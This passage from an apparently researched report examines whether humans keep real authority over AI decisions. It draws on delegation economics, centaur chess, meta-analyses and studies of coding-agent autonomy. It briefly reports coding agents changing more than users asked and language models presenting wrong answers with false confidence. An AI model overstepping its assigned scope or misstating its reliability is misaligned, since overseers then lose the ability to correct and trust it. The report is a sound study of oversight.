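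There is little sign that the 85% AI made recruiters look less closely than they would have alone. They spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and clicked on about as much information. Those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds more. The weaker AI seems to have made people look harder, perhaps because they had to compare its doubtful verdict with their own.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Their interventions lowered this to 74%. If anything, he argued, they were not "asleep" enough. He also noted that the instructions gave the two AIs different verbal descriptions as well as different accuracy figures. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes".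 The wording could have affected the recruiters as much as the numbers did. Collins doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he was more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

Keeping real authority helps only people who can tell which recommendations to reject. The nearly perfect AI raised the accuracy of more experienced recruiters by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the less experienced. The more experienced recruiters seem to have overruled it more often, which was almost always a mistake with that AI.

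### Models in which human effort adapts

*Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 paper, models a person who dislikes effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. Designers have often assumed instead that a human reviewer catches the same share of errors whatever the machine does. In the model, a central coordinator sends each task to an AI, a person, or an AI with a person reviewing its work. The coordinator and the person reach an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing course alone. In numerical experiments, assigning tasks this way improved the performance of the whole system within set limits on accuracy and cost. The people in the experiments were simulated, so the results show that the method works if real people behave as they do in the model.

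*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with an AI's help. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, which fits the models. Yet they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident.

Employers and workers may also disagree about when to stop checking. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who wants as many successful projects as possible and ignores what the AI costs to run on each one. The firm pays that cost, so it prefers more human effort on each project. As the AI is scaled up, the worker stops contributing while the firm still wants him to continue. This happens even when he judges the AI's ability correctly, so better information about the AI would not remove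 the conflict.

Evidence from real workplaces is still limited. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers related to the design of work with AI and found only 14 that dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

### Paying to keep the right to decide

In all these models, people care about a decision only for its result and the effort it takes. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that people also value the right to decide for its own sake. In the experiment, a participant could keep a decision or hand it to a partner, and stated the minimum effort the partner would have to promise for her to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her.

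The researchers then presented the possible payments from each choice as two lotteries, with no decision attached, and asked each participant what the two lotteries were worth to her. If she cared only about money, they should have been worth the same. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing the decision over, which means they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

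This preference can be added to Aghion and Tirole's formula. If settling a case herself is worth an extra v to the person, her best effort becomes

E = (1 − αe)B/c + v/c

Suppose, for illustration, that v is a tenth of B. With the best agent in the earlier example, her E would be 0.21 instead of 0.11, and the agent's share of informed decisions would be 79% instead of 89%. The extra term stays the same however good the agent gets, so even with an agent that always found the option she wanted, she would still settle about one case in ten herself.

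But this assumes that people value making the decision. They may value only the right to make it, which a person can keep while approving everything an agent proposes. In that case v would make her reluctant to give up her veto but no more likely to use it. Bartling and colleagues also measured what people would pay to avoid handing a decision to another person, and people may feel differently about handing one to a machine. Their result is good evidence that people will resist losing formal authority, but much weaker evidence that they will keep real authority.

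### Where the comparison with an employee fails

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more often a boss decides for herself, the less her employee's investigation matters and the less he investigates. A boss who delegates loses control but gets an employee who works harder, which Aghion and Tirole give as one of the main reasons to delegate.

An AI agent's e depends on its training, tools and computing power, and does not rise when the user stops interfering. The formula for the user's best effort still works, because it takes e as given. But the only thing she now gains by giving up control is time. Checking the agent's work more often takes more of her time but does not lower e.

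In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run firm always gives its bosses slightly too many people to supervise, because employees work harder when they know the boss is too busy to overrule them. This advice doesn't carry over to AI agents, because overloading their supervisors reduces the firm's control without making the agents work harder.

A boss may want to promise an employee the final say, because the employee will then investigate more. An AI agent doesn't put in more effort when its user gives up the right to overrule it, so she has good reason to keep that right even as she uses it less and less. The approval step will probably stay in place for years and hardly ever change a decision.

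The reasons for disagreement also differ. An employee may favour the wrong project because it helps his career. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no ambition of its own and is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. On this view, the authority an approver loses goes to the people who configure the agent. That is plausible when the configuration works as intended. But an agent may also favour an unsuitable option because of an unintended flaw in its training, in which case the approver loses authority and no other person gains it.

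A firm can usually do something about an employee whose aims differ from its own. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that the main theories of delegation all assume an organisation can reset the limits of what it delegates through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. A company that rents an AI model can monitor and restrict it, but often has little say over its training. If many companies use the same model, they may also all be wrong about α at once, whereas misjudging an employee usually affects only one firm.

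The employee in Aghion and Tirole's model also admits when his investigation has failed, whereas a language model can present a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. In the formula, a confident mistake counts as an unsuitable recommendation and so lowers α. A person who has mostly seen an agent do easy tasks may overestimate α for hard ones, and will then check the agent's work too little on the tasks that most need checking.

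The law has had to deal with the gap between formal and real authority among people. Aghion and Tirole cite a common view that a boss should be liable for harm when she could have intervened and the employee cannot afford to pay. They also cite a growing view among legal specialists that liability should reflect real authority, and so fall more heavily on those who oversee fewer activities. An AI agent cannot pay damages, so the common view would leave the approver liable for decisions she no longer really makes. Under the newer view, a person supervising dozens of agents would be less liable for what each one does, and nobody might be liable for some of the harm unless the agent's developer was.

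## What a human adds once the machine is better, from chess to language models, 1998 to 2026

A person who approves almost everything an agent proposes can still be useful if she overrules it at the right moments. Chess has the longest record of whether people can do this once a machine is better than they are. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew a six-game match 3–3 in which both could consult a chess program, or engine. The engine was meant to calculate exact sequences of moves and catch blunders while the human planned.

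Two claims about such a team are easy to confuse. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write P(H) for the performance of the human alone, P(A) for the machine alone and P(H+A) for the two together. Then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation means the machine helps the human. Synergy means the team beats whichever partner is better alone. When that partner is the machine, synergy measures what the human adds. The León match could show neither, because both players had the same help. Evidence of synergy requires games between teams and unaided engines.

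### Teams against engines, 2005 to 2017

Such games began in 2005 with online "freestyle" tournaments, which were open to any combination of people and computers. Players called a human-computer team a centaur. In the first event, two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were two American amateurs with modest club ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and beat teams that included strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their win became the standard example of skill at working with machines mattering more than skill at the task.

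Later events were less one-sided. An entrant using Hydra won the second tournament, in 2006. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who reported on the series, wrote that the organisers then planned to give players more time so that humans could play "a more constructive role". In 2007 an engine running alone on 32 processors won the qualifying stage of the sixth event, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. But it came sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

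A few tournament wins are weak evidence, since luck and hardware affect them too. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared the quality of the moves instead, using a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 freestyle performances from the 2005–2008 tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the move played was the one Stockfish rated best, but slightly under half when they were ranked by the average size of the mistakes. The teams therefore probably had an edge in those years, but its size depends on the measure.

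The most detailed count comes from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), which describes a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants after 18 of its 29 rounds. By then teams had played 96 games against unaided engines, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap at least that large would have appeared by chance about one time in ten. The teams also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and about 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often.

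The teams' lead also depended on the opponent. Two entrants used a private engine on very powerful hardware, and the teams won four, lost four and drew 22 of their 30 games against it. Their whole advantage came from the other engines, against which they won 20 games and lost nine. The human contribution had already become hard to detect against the best-equipped machine.

The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists a team as the winner, with 20.5 points from 29 games. That result alone is little evidence of what a human adds, because only two of the 30 entrants relied entirely on engines.

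According to Nickel, people still contributed by managing the clock, choosing which positions deserved longer analysis, comparing several engines, and picking between moves the engines rated as equal. They also made mistakes when operating the software and used up time that an unattended engine would have spent calculating.

In one game Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won by starting an attack with a queen check. Several engines rated the position as a draw, and he trusted them and exchanged into an even endgame. While Günes was thinking, his opponent was running a different engine, Komodo, and saw from its analysis how strong the check was. In later tests the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to rank the check first, while Stockfish needed three. The useful human skill here would have been to doubt the engines in that position or to consult another one.

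In 2017 an engine playing alone won another tournament on the same server, and the best human-computer team came third. That December, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day by playing against itself, and Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) declared the era of human-computer teams over. Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers. No single event establishes whether he was right or when that changed, but the teams' advantage seems to have disappeared sometime between 2014 and the early 2020s.

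### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess provides a longer series. Players have days for each move and may use engines, and world championship finals last for years. The table shows how many more games the champion won than lost in each of six finals.

| World championship final | Years | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 |
| 28th | 2013–2016 | 4 |
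| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1, for each of ten joint champions |
| 34th | 2024– | Unfinished |

The Washington Times (2016) reported that the 28th world correspondence chess champion won four of his 16 games and drew the rest, and that 87% of all games in that final were draws. He attributed his success to patience and to feeding the computer more good ideas than his opponents did. His successor won three games, according to the official table, ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Jon Edwards, the 32nd champion, attributed his score to "considerable fortune", since one of his wins came from a clerical error.

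In the 33rd final, 126 of the 136 games ended in draws. Tani (2025) explained in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten were wins only because one player, a former champion, had died. The ten opponents awarded those wins shared the title. When Tani reported on the 34th final in 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all in draws.

These results show that differences between finalists now rarely decide games. No unattended engine takes part, so the results do not directly show that one would do as well. Most experts also believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so humans could be contributing without affecting the scores. Still, if some players were adding much more than others, they would probably win occasionally.

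Edwards argued that he did add something. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he said that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were human ideas he had checked by computer, and that engines were weak at long-term planning when the pawns were locked. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from an earlier game. Engines of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead in an endgame, but a player who understood that type of endgame could see that Black would draw. Edwards chose another move, reached a different endgame and won.

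Edwards's example from the world final is less encouraging. He had a four-step plan to make Black push two pawns forward, and the first two steps took dozens of moves. The third would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn anyway. Edwards thought plans of this kind might be the main hope humans had left.

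Krakowski and colleagues studied conventional, team and engine tournaments. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi's summary of that research, traditional chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines were available, while skill in choosing, configuring and tuning engines became important. Direct measurements of synergy between people and machines remain rare. Of the 84 recent groups of chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven evaluated it, and none of those concerned a language model.

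### The arithmetic of disagreement

A simple calculation shows why a human partner stops helping. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and a person answers the same questions correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is.

Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is. The AI is right and the person wrong on 19 questions (95 × 0.2), and the person is right and the AI wrong on 4 (5 × 0.8). They therefore disagree on 23 questions, and the person is right on 4 of those. On one more question both are wrong, and because they agree, nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

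Following the AI every time gives 95 correct answers. Someone who could identify the four disagreements in which the person is right would get 99. The person's knowledge of the answers is useful only if she can also tell when she is right and the AI is wrong.

The next table keeps the person at 80% and improves the AI.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 | Cases where the person is right | Person's share of disagreements |
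|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 95% | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| 99% | 20.6 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 20.1 | 0.08 | 0.4% |

As the machine's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, the number of disagreements hardly changes, because nearly all of them come from the person's mistakes. A conscientious reviewer would still have almost as many cases to think about, but only a fifth as many machine errors to find.

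How good does her judgement have to be? Let p be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. Let d be the fraction of disagreements in which she overrules the AI when she is right, and f the fraction in which she overrules it when she is wrong. The team's accuracy is

p + (1 − p)hd − p(1 − h)f

so overruling helps only if

d/f > [p/(1 − p)] / [h/(1 − h)]

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this is 19/4, or 4.75, so she must be nearly five times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she must be almost 25 times as likely.

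Suppose a reviewer insists on her own answer in half the cases where she is right and a tenth of those where she is wrong. She raises the accuracy of the 90% AI to 92.2% and that of the 95% AI to only 95.1%, and she lowers that of the 99% AI to 97.4%, although her judgement is equally good each time. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", because a person has far fewer chances to improve a superior machine's choice than to spoil it.

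But accuracy counts every mistake equally. With the 99% AI, this reviewer fixes 0.4 errors per 100 questions and introduces about two. She is still worth having if an error she fixes would have done more than five times as much harm as one she introduces. That could easily be true when an agent might delete a database and a mistaken refusal wastes only a few minutes. It is less likely for routine choices.

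The assumption of independent errors matters too. If the AI and the person find the same questions hard, she may be right on only one of the AI's five mistakes instead of four, even though her overall accuracy is still 80%. She could then add at most one correct answer in 100. Someone with lower overall accuracy could add more if she were good at the questions the AI got wrong. Predicting whether a reviewer will help therefore requires knowing how well she does on the AI's errors, which a general test of her ability may not measure well.

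### Two meta-analyses, 2024 and 2026

In experiments, people have usually failed to pick out the right cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination showed no synergy, meaning it did not beat the better of the two partners. It did worse by 0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between averages in standard deviations (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did show augmentation, meaning it did better than people alone, by 0.64 on the same scale.

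The average combines two opposite results. Working together improved on people's performance when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI alone was better. This is expected because a stronger partner can gain from listening to a weaker one if she mostly trusts her own judgment, while a weaker partner with the final say must mostly defer to the stronger one. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by always following it.

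Most of the AI systems in that review classified or predicted things and did not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies, and used AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract their data. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

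The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is not good evidence that teams are getting worse. The result does suggest that switching from classifiers to language models has not solved the problem. The data call for caution because results varied enormously between experiments and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the average AI in the sample is probably well behind the best systems of late 2026.

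Requiring a team to outperform the better of its two members is also a demanding standard. An employer could match that standard without teamwork only by knowing beforehand whether the person or the AI was better at each task. When nobody knows this, a team that outperforms the person but not the AI may be the best arrangement available.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task tended to show more augmentation and more synergy than experiments that didn't divide the work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It makes sense, though, since a person who does her own part of a job doesn't have to guess when to overrule the AI on its part.

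### Quiz experts with a choice of agents

People and language models can do better together than either does alone under favourable conditions, as they did in a question-answering game that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In the study, 23 expert players and 16 AI agents took part in 24 matches. A player could delegate a question to an agent without seeing its answer, or see an agent's suggestion and decide whether to adopt it. Players made 387 decisions about delegating and 1,440 about adopting.

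Players made fairly few mistakes about when to rely on the AI. They failed to use correct suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities and over-relied on misleading ones in 1.5%. The players were experts, and each presumably knew things that the agents did not, so their errors probably differed from the agents' errors more than those of most experimental participants do. A study of only 23 players shows that synergy is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

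When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting which of them was right. Players therefore could not reliably settle disagreements by overruling the AI only when its confidence was low.

When an AI suggestion agreed with a player's wrong first answer, the rate of under-reliance rose to 60.7%. Under-reliance means failing to follow a correct suggestion, so another agent had presumably offered one. Gor and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Consulting several agents increases the chance that one of them is right, but also the chance that one will support the person's mistake.

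### Adviser, coach or delegate

In the question-answering matches, people mostly used their right to decide well. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which using it cost people money. The study's 243 participants played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips whose values differed between players, and knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. After nine turns, players kept whatever value they had gained.

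Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. As an adviser, the model recommended a proposal before the player made one. As a coach, it commented on a proposal the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the proposal and acted for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn and act for themselves. The researchers had already found that groups of only AI agents traded better than groups of people.

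44% of players preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate, yet only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. In all three conditions, proposals written by the AI created more value than those written by people. But players changed, overrode or ignored suggestions from the adviser and the coach, and their trades drifted back towards what people do without help. Zhu and colleagues call this the "human filter". The delegate did better because its proposals skipped this filter, not because it was a better negotiator.

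The preference for the adviser fits the finding of Bartling and colleagues that people will give up money to keep the right to decide. In the bargaining game, however, part of the benefit of delegating went to other players. The delegates tended to propose trades that were good for both sides, and they raised the gains of players who were not using the AI by 21.6%. There was only suggestive evidence that players themselves gained from delegating. A player who kept control therefore gave up less of her own gain than the group totals suggest.

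Filtering the AI's suggestions may also not always have been a mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that players altered suggestions to fit cautious social norms. A player might have turned down a profitable proposal because it seemed greedy, and been content with the result. The experiment counted only chip values, which the researchers had assigned, so it could not measure any other goals that the AI might have missed. Outside the laboratory, a negotiator may care about keeping a supplier's goodwill, or about something she would find hard to put into words.

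### What keeps a human contribution useful

Chess is close to the worst case for a human working with a machine, because both see the whole board, the aim is fixed, and the machine can practise against itself without limit. Most work differs in at least one of these respects, so what happened to human-machine teams in chess does not show that people will soon have nothing to add elsewhere. People can keep contributing where they have different information from the machine, make different errors, or have goals that only they know.

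Different information is the most dependable of these, because it also helps a person decide when to overrule the agent. Suppose an agent proposes to remove an old feature from a program, and the programmer knows from a phone call that one large customer still uses it. She can overrule the agent on this point and trust it on the rest, even if it is better than she is at programming. But this advantage lasts only while the agent lacks the information. If the company gives the agent access to its calls and emails, the programmer may have nothing to add on such questions.

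It is harder for a team to benefit when its human and machine members make different errors. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated chess teams by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human play, with Leela, a far stronger engine. Choosing the right partner at each move could have improved the team's play a lot, so even a much weaker player can have useful ideas, but they are hard to recognise. Shoresh also trained a network that had no chess expertise to judge which partner to rely on in a given position, so a machine might also take over the job of choosing between the human's move and the machine's.

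A person can help an AI system by making different errors from it, but a second AI system can do this too, as Komodo did for Günes's opponent. A second model costs little to run, and boredom does not affect its work. It cannot fully replace a person, however, because models from different families may still make similar errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues note about their own automated checks. A human reviewer is most useful for catching the mistakes that the models share, provided she does not make them too.

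Goals determine what counts as a right answer, so an agent can be better than its user at every technical question and still build something she does not want. This is why the best human share in Douer and Meyer's model rose when the machine's priorities differed from the person's. Ciancarini and Pareschi likewise expect human involvement to stay valuable in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions, even after it has become harmful in choosing individual moves. For example, people inside AI companies still set the direction of research in 2026.

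A person can contribute goals without reviewing every step. If she states them fully before the agent starts, the agent can apply them to thousands of choices she will never see. But people often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. A user who gives the agent a broad goal and looks only at the finished product can still correct the agent then, as long as the work is easy to redo and the problem is visible in the result.

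## How many decisions people hand to coding agents, 2025 to 2026

Programmers using coding agents choose how much to hand over and can change that with every instruction, whereas in most laboratory experiments researchers decide what kind of AI help each person gets. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published large studies of how their customers make this choice, based on logs that only the companies can see. University researchers collected smaller sets of sessions from public projects, which provide a partial check on the companies' findings.

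### How Anthropic attributed decisions

Anthropic's June 2026 study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model analysed the transcripts. It listed every meaningful decision in each session, labelled it as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in a session.

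The task of the programmer who typed "fix the failing tests" might have involved three planning decisions, which were to repair the tests, to rewrite one that was out of date, and to stop once everything passed. She made only the first, so her planning share would be 33% and her execution share zero. The average planning share of 70% suggests that most users say more than she did or correct the agent as they go.

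These averages give every session equal weight, however many decisions it contains. If a user makes two of the four execution decisions in a short session and five of the 100 in a long one, her average share is 27.5%, but she makes only seven of the 104 decisions, or about 7%. If agents make a larger share of decisions in long sessions, people's share of all execution decisions is well below 20%.

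The study also counted the agent's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of one instruction and everything the agent did in response. The agent took about ten actions per turn on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

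Experts set off longer chains of actions than novices. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on knowledge of the subject rather than programming. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce.

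Part of this gap exists because experts do different work. Anthropic controlled for the kind of work and its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. With those controls, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Even 41% may be too high, because the model rated expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, and a precise instruction may give the agent more to do.

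An agent can therefore take a long chain of actions whether an expert has settled a dozen questions in her instruction and left it to carry out her answers, or a user has said very little and left it to plan. We can distinguish these cases only by counting decisions.

Users who knew more about the subject also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of software workers' rate. This fits the idea that people mainly contribute goals and knowledge the agent lacks, although the same model rated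 both expertise and success.

All these results depend on that model's reading of the transcripts, and attributing decisions is probably the hardest part. A user who picks one of two approaches has made a decision, but the agent may have chosen which two to offer. If the agent settles a question without mentioning it, the model may not list the decision. Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But checking whether code changed is much easier than checking who decided to change it. Anthropic says that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

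The study also left out non-interactive use, in which agents run without a person typing instructions as they go. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions there, so the averages may overstate their share of decisions across all agent work. But agent logs also miss the work that people choose to do without an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 51% said they worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

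### Longer runs, fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it stops and how users supervise it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came from a small minority of turns.

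Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by February meant averaging about five a day. People who used the agent that much may have trusted it more from the start, so some of the rise could reflect who keeps using the product rather than what they learn from experience.

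Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. More interruptions are a sign that people are still watching, though many interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake.

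The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which returned a planning decision to the user.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the closest the February study comes to showing that people intervene less as an agent improves, but the staff were also gaining experience and the product was changing.

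People appear to be less involved in harder work, according to data from customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifier found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step gets harder as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

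### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The most useful independent data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the rest mostly used agents from other companies. The Claude Code results can be compared with Anthropic's.

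| Claude Code turns | Anthropic, to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile length | Over 45 minutes at its January peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| Agent's questions to the user | More frequent than interruptions on complex tasks | About 3% of turns |

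Both sources show mostly short turns with a few very long ones, but they differ on how often agents ask for clarification. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agent asked, compared with Anthropic's figures. The two groups of users differ, and the researchers may have counted different things as questions.

The logging tool also records whether the person or the agent wrote each line of code that went into the project. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of that code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. This is the clearest sign in these data that execution is passing to agents. But the sample also grew, from 205 projects in the April release to 707 in September, and newcomers may work differently from the first volunteers.

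Over the same period, users interrupted the agent and objected to its work at roughly stable rates. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so they do not seem to have become passive. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model identified the pushback, and it matched human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts.

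The timing of interruptions also suggests that people keep control of planning. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent writes a plan before changing anything. Finishing such a plan accounted for 0.1% of the agent's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code.

Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This matches the division Anthropic found, but a single execution decision can do a lot of damage. Baumann and colleagues found that contributions written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many detectable security flaws per line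 as those written jointly by people and agents, although the two kinds of work may have differed in other ways.

Students describe the same split. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 52% of 33 students agreed that they had made the main decisions in a project built with coding agents. One compared himself to an engineer and the AI to a bricklayer. But only 33% felt that the specification, which sets out what the software should do, was truly theirs. Agents had submitted most of the specifications. Some planning may therefore pass to an agent while the student still feels in charge of it.

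More independent data are becoming available. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined part of the SWE-chat collection with 14,789 other sessions, going back to September 2024. Public collections like these exclude most private company code, and SWE-chat also misses some failures because it captures a session only if the developer keeps some of the work.

### Whether better models cause people to delegate more

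Between 2025 and 2026 the models improved, users gained experience, companies changed their products and people brought new kinds of tasks. Any of these changes could have raised the agent's share of decisions. Anthropic's 70% and 20% are averages over seven months, so by themselves they don't show whether the share rose.

Anthropic argued in February that capability was not the only cause of longer turns, since the longest turns had grown smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This is weak evidence, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and the chart's seven-day average smooths any jumps further. The newsletter Latent Space instead saw a dip in the chart when the number of users suddenly doubled and a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

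The dip shows how much a change in the user population can affect the measured percentile. Suppose new users double the number of turns, and all their turns are short. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the measured 99.9th percentile falls to the old 99.8th even though nobody has changed their behaviour. An influx of beginners can therefore hide a real increase in delegation.

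Comparing groups with access to the same product gives stronger evidence that capability alone is not enough for people to hand decisions to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Codex, OpenAI's agent. The table shows how the groups compared in June 2026.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex in the last 28 days | Share of AI output produced through Codex, not ChatGPT |
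|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on context, such as access to the relevant files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits. But comparing groups at a single point in time can't show what happens when a model improves. All three groups might delegate more with a better model and still differ widely in how much they delegate.

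Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. They also found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The growth in long tasks probably reflects greater delegation, but the share could also rise if users submitted more requests, since each request is another chance to include a long task. Better models, practice or new product features could each account for much of the increase.

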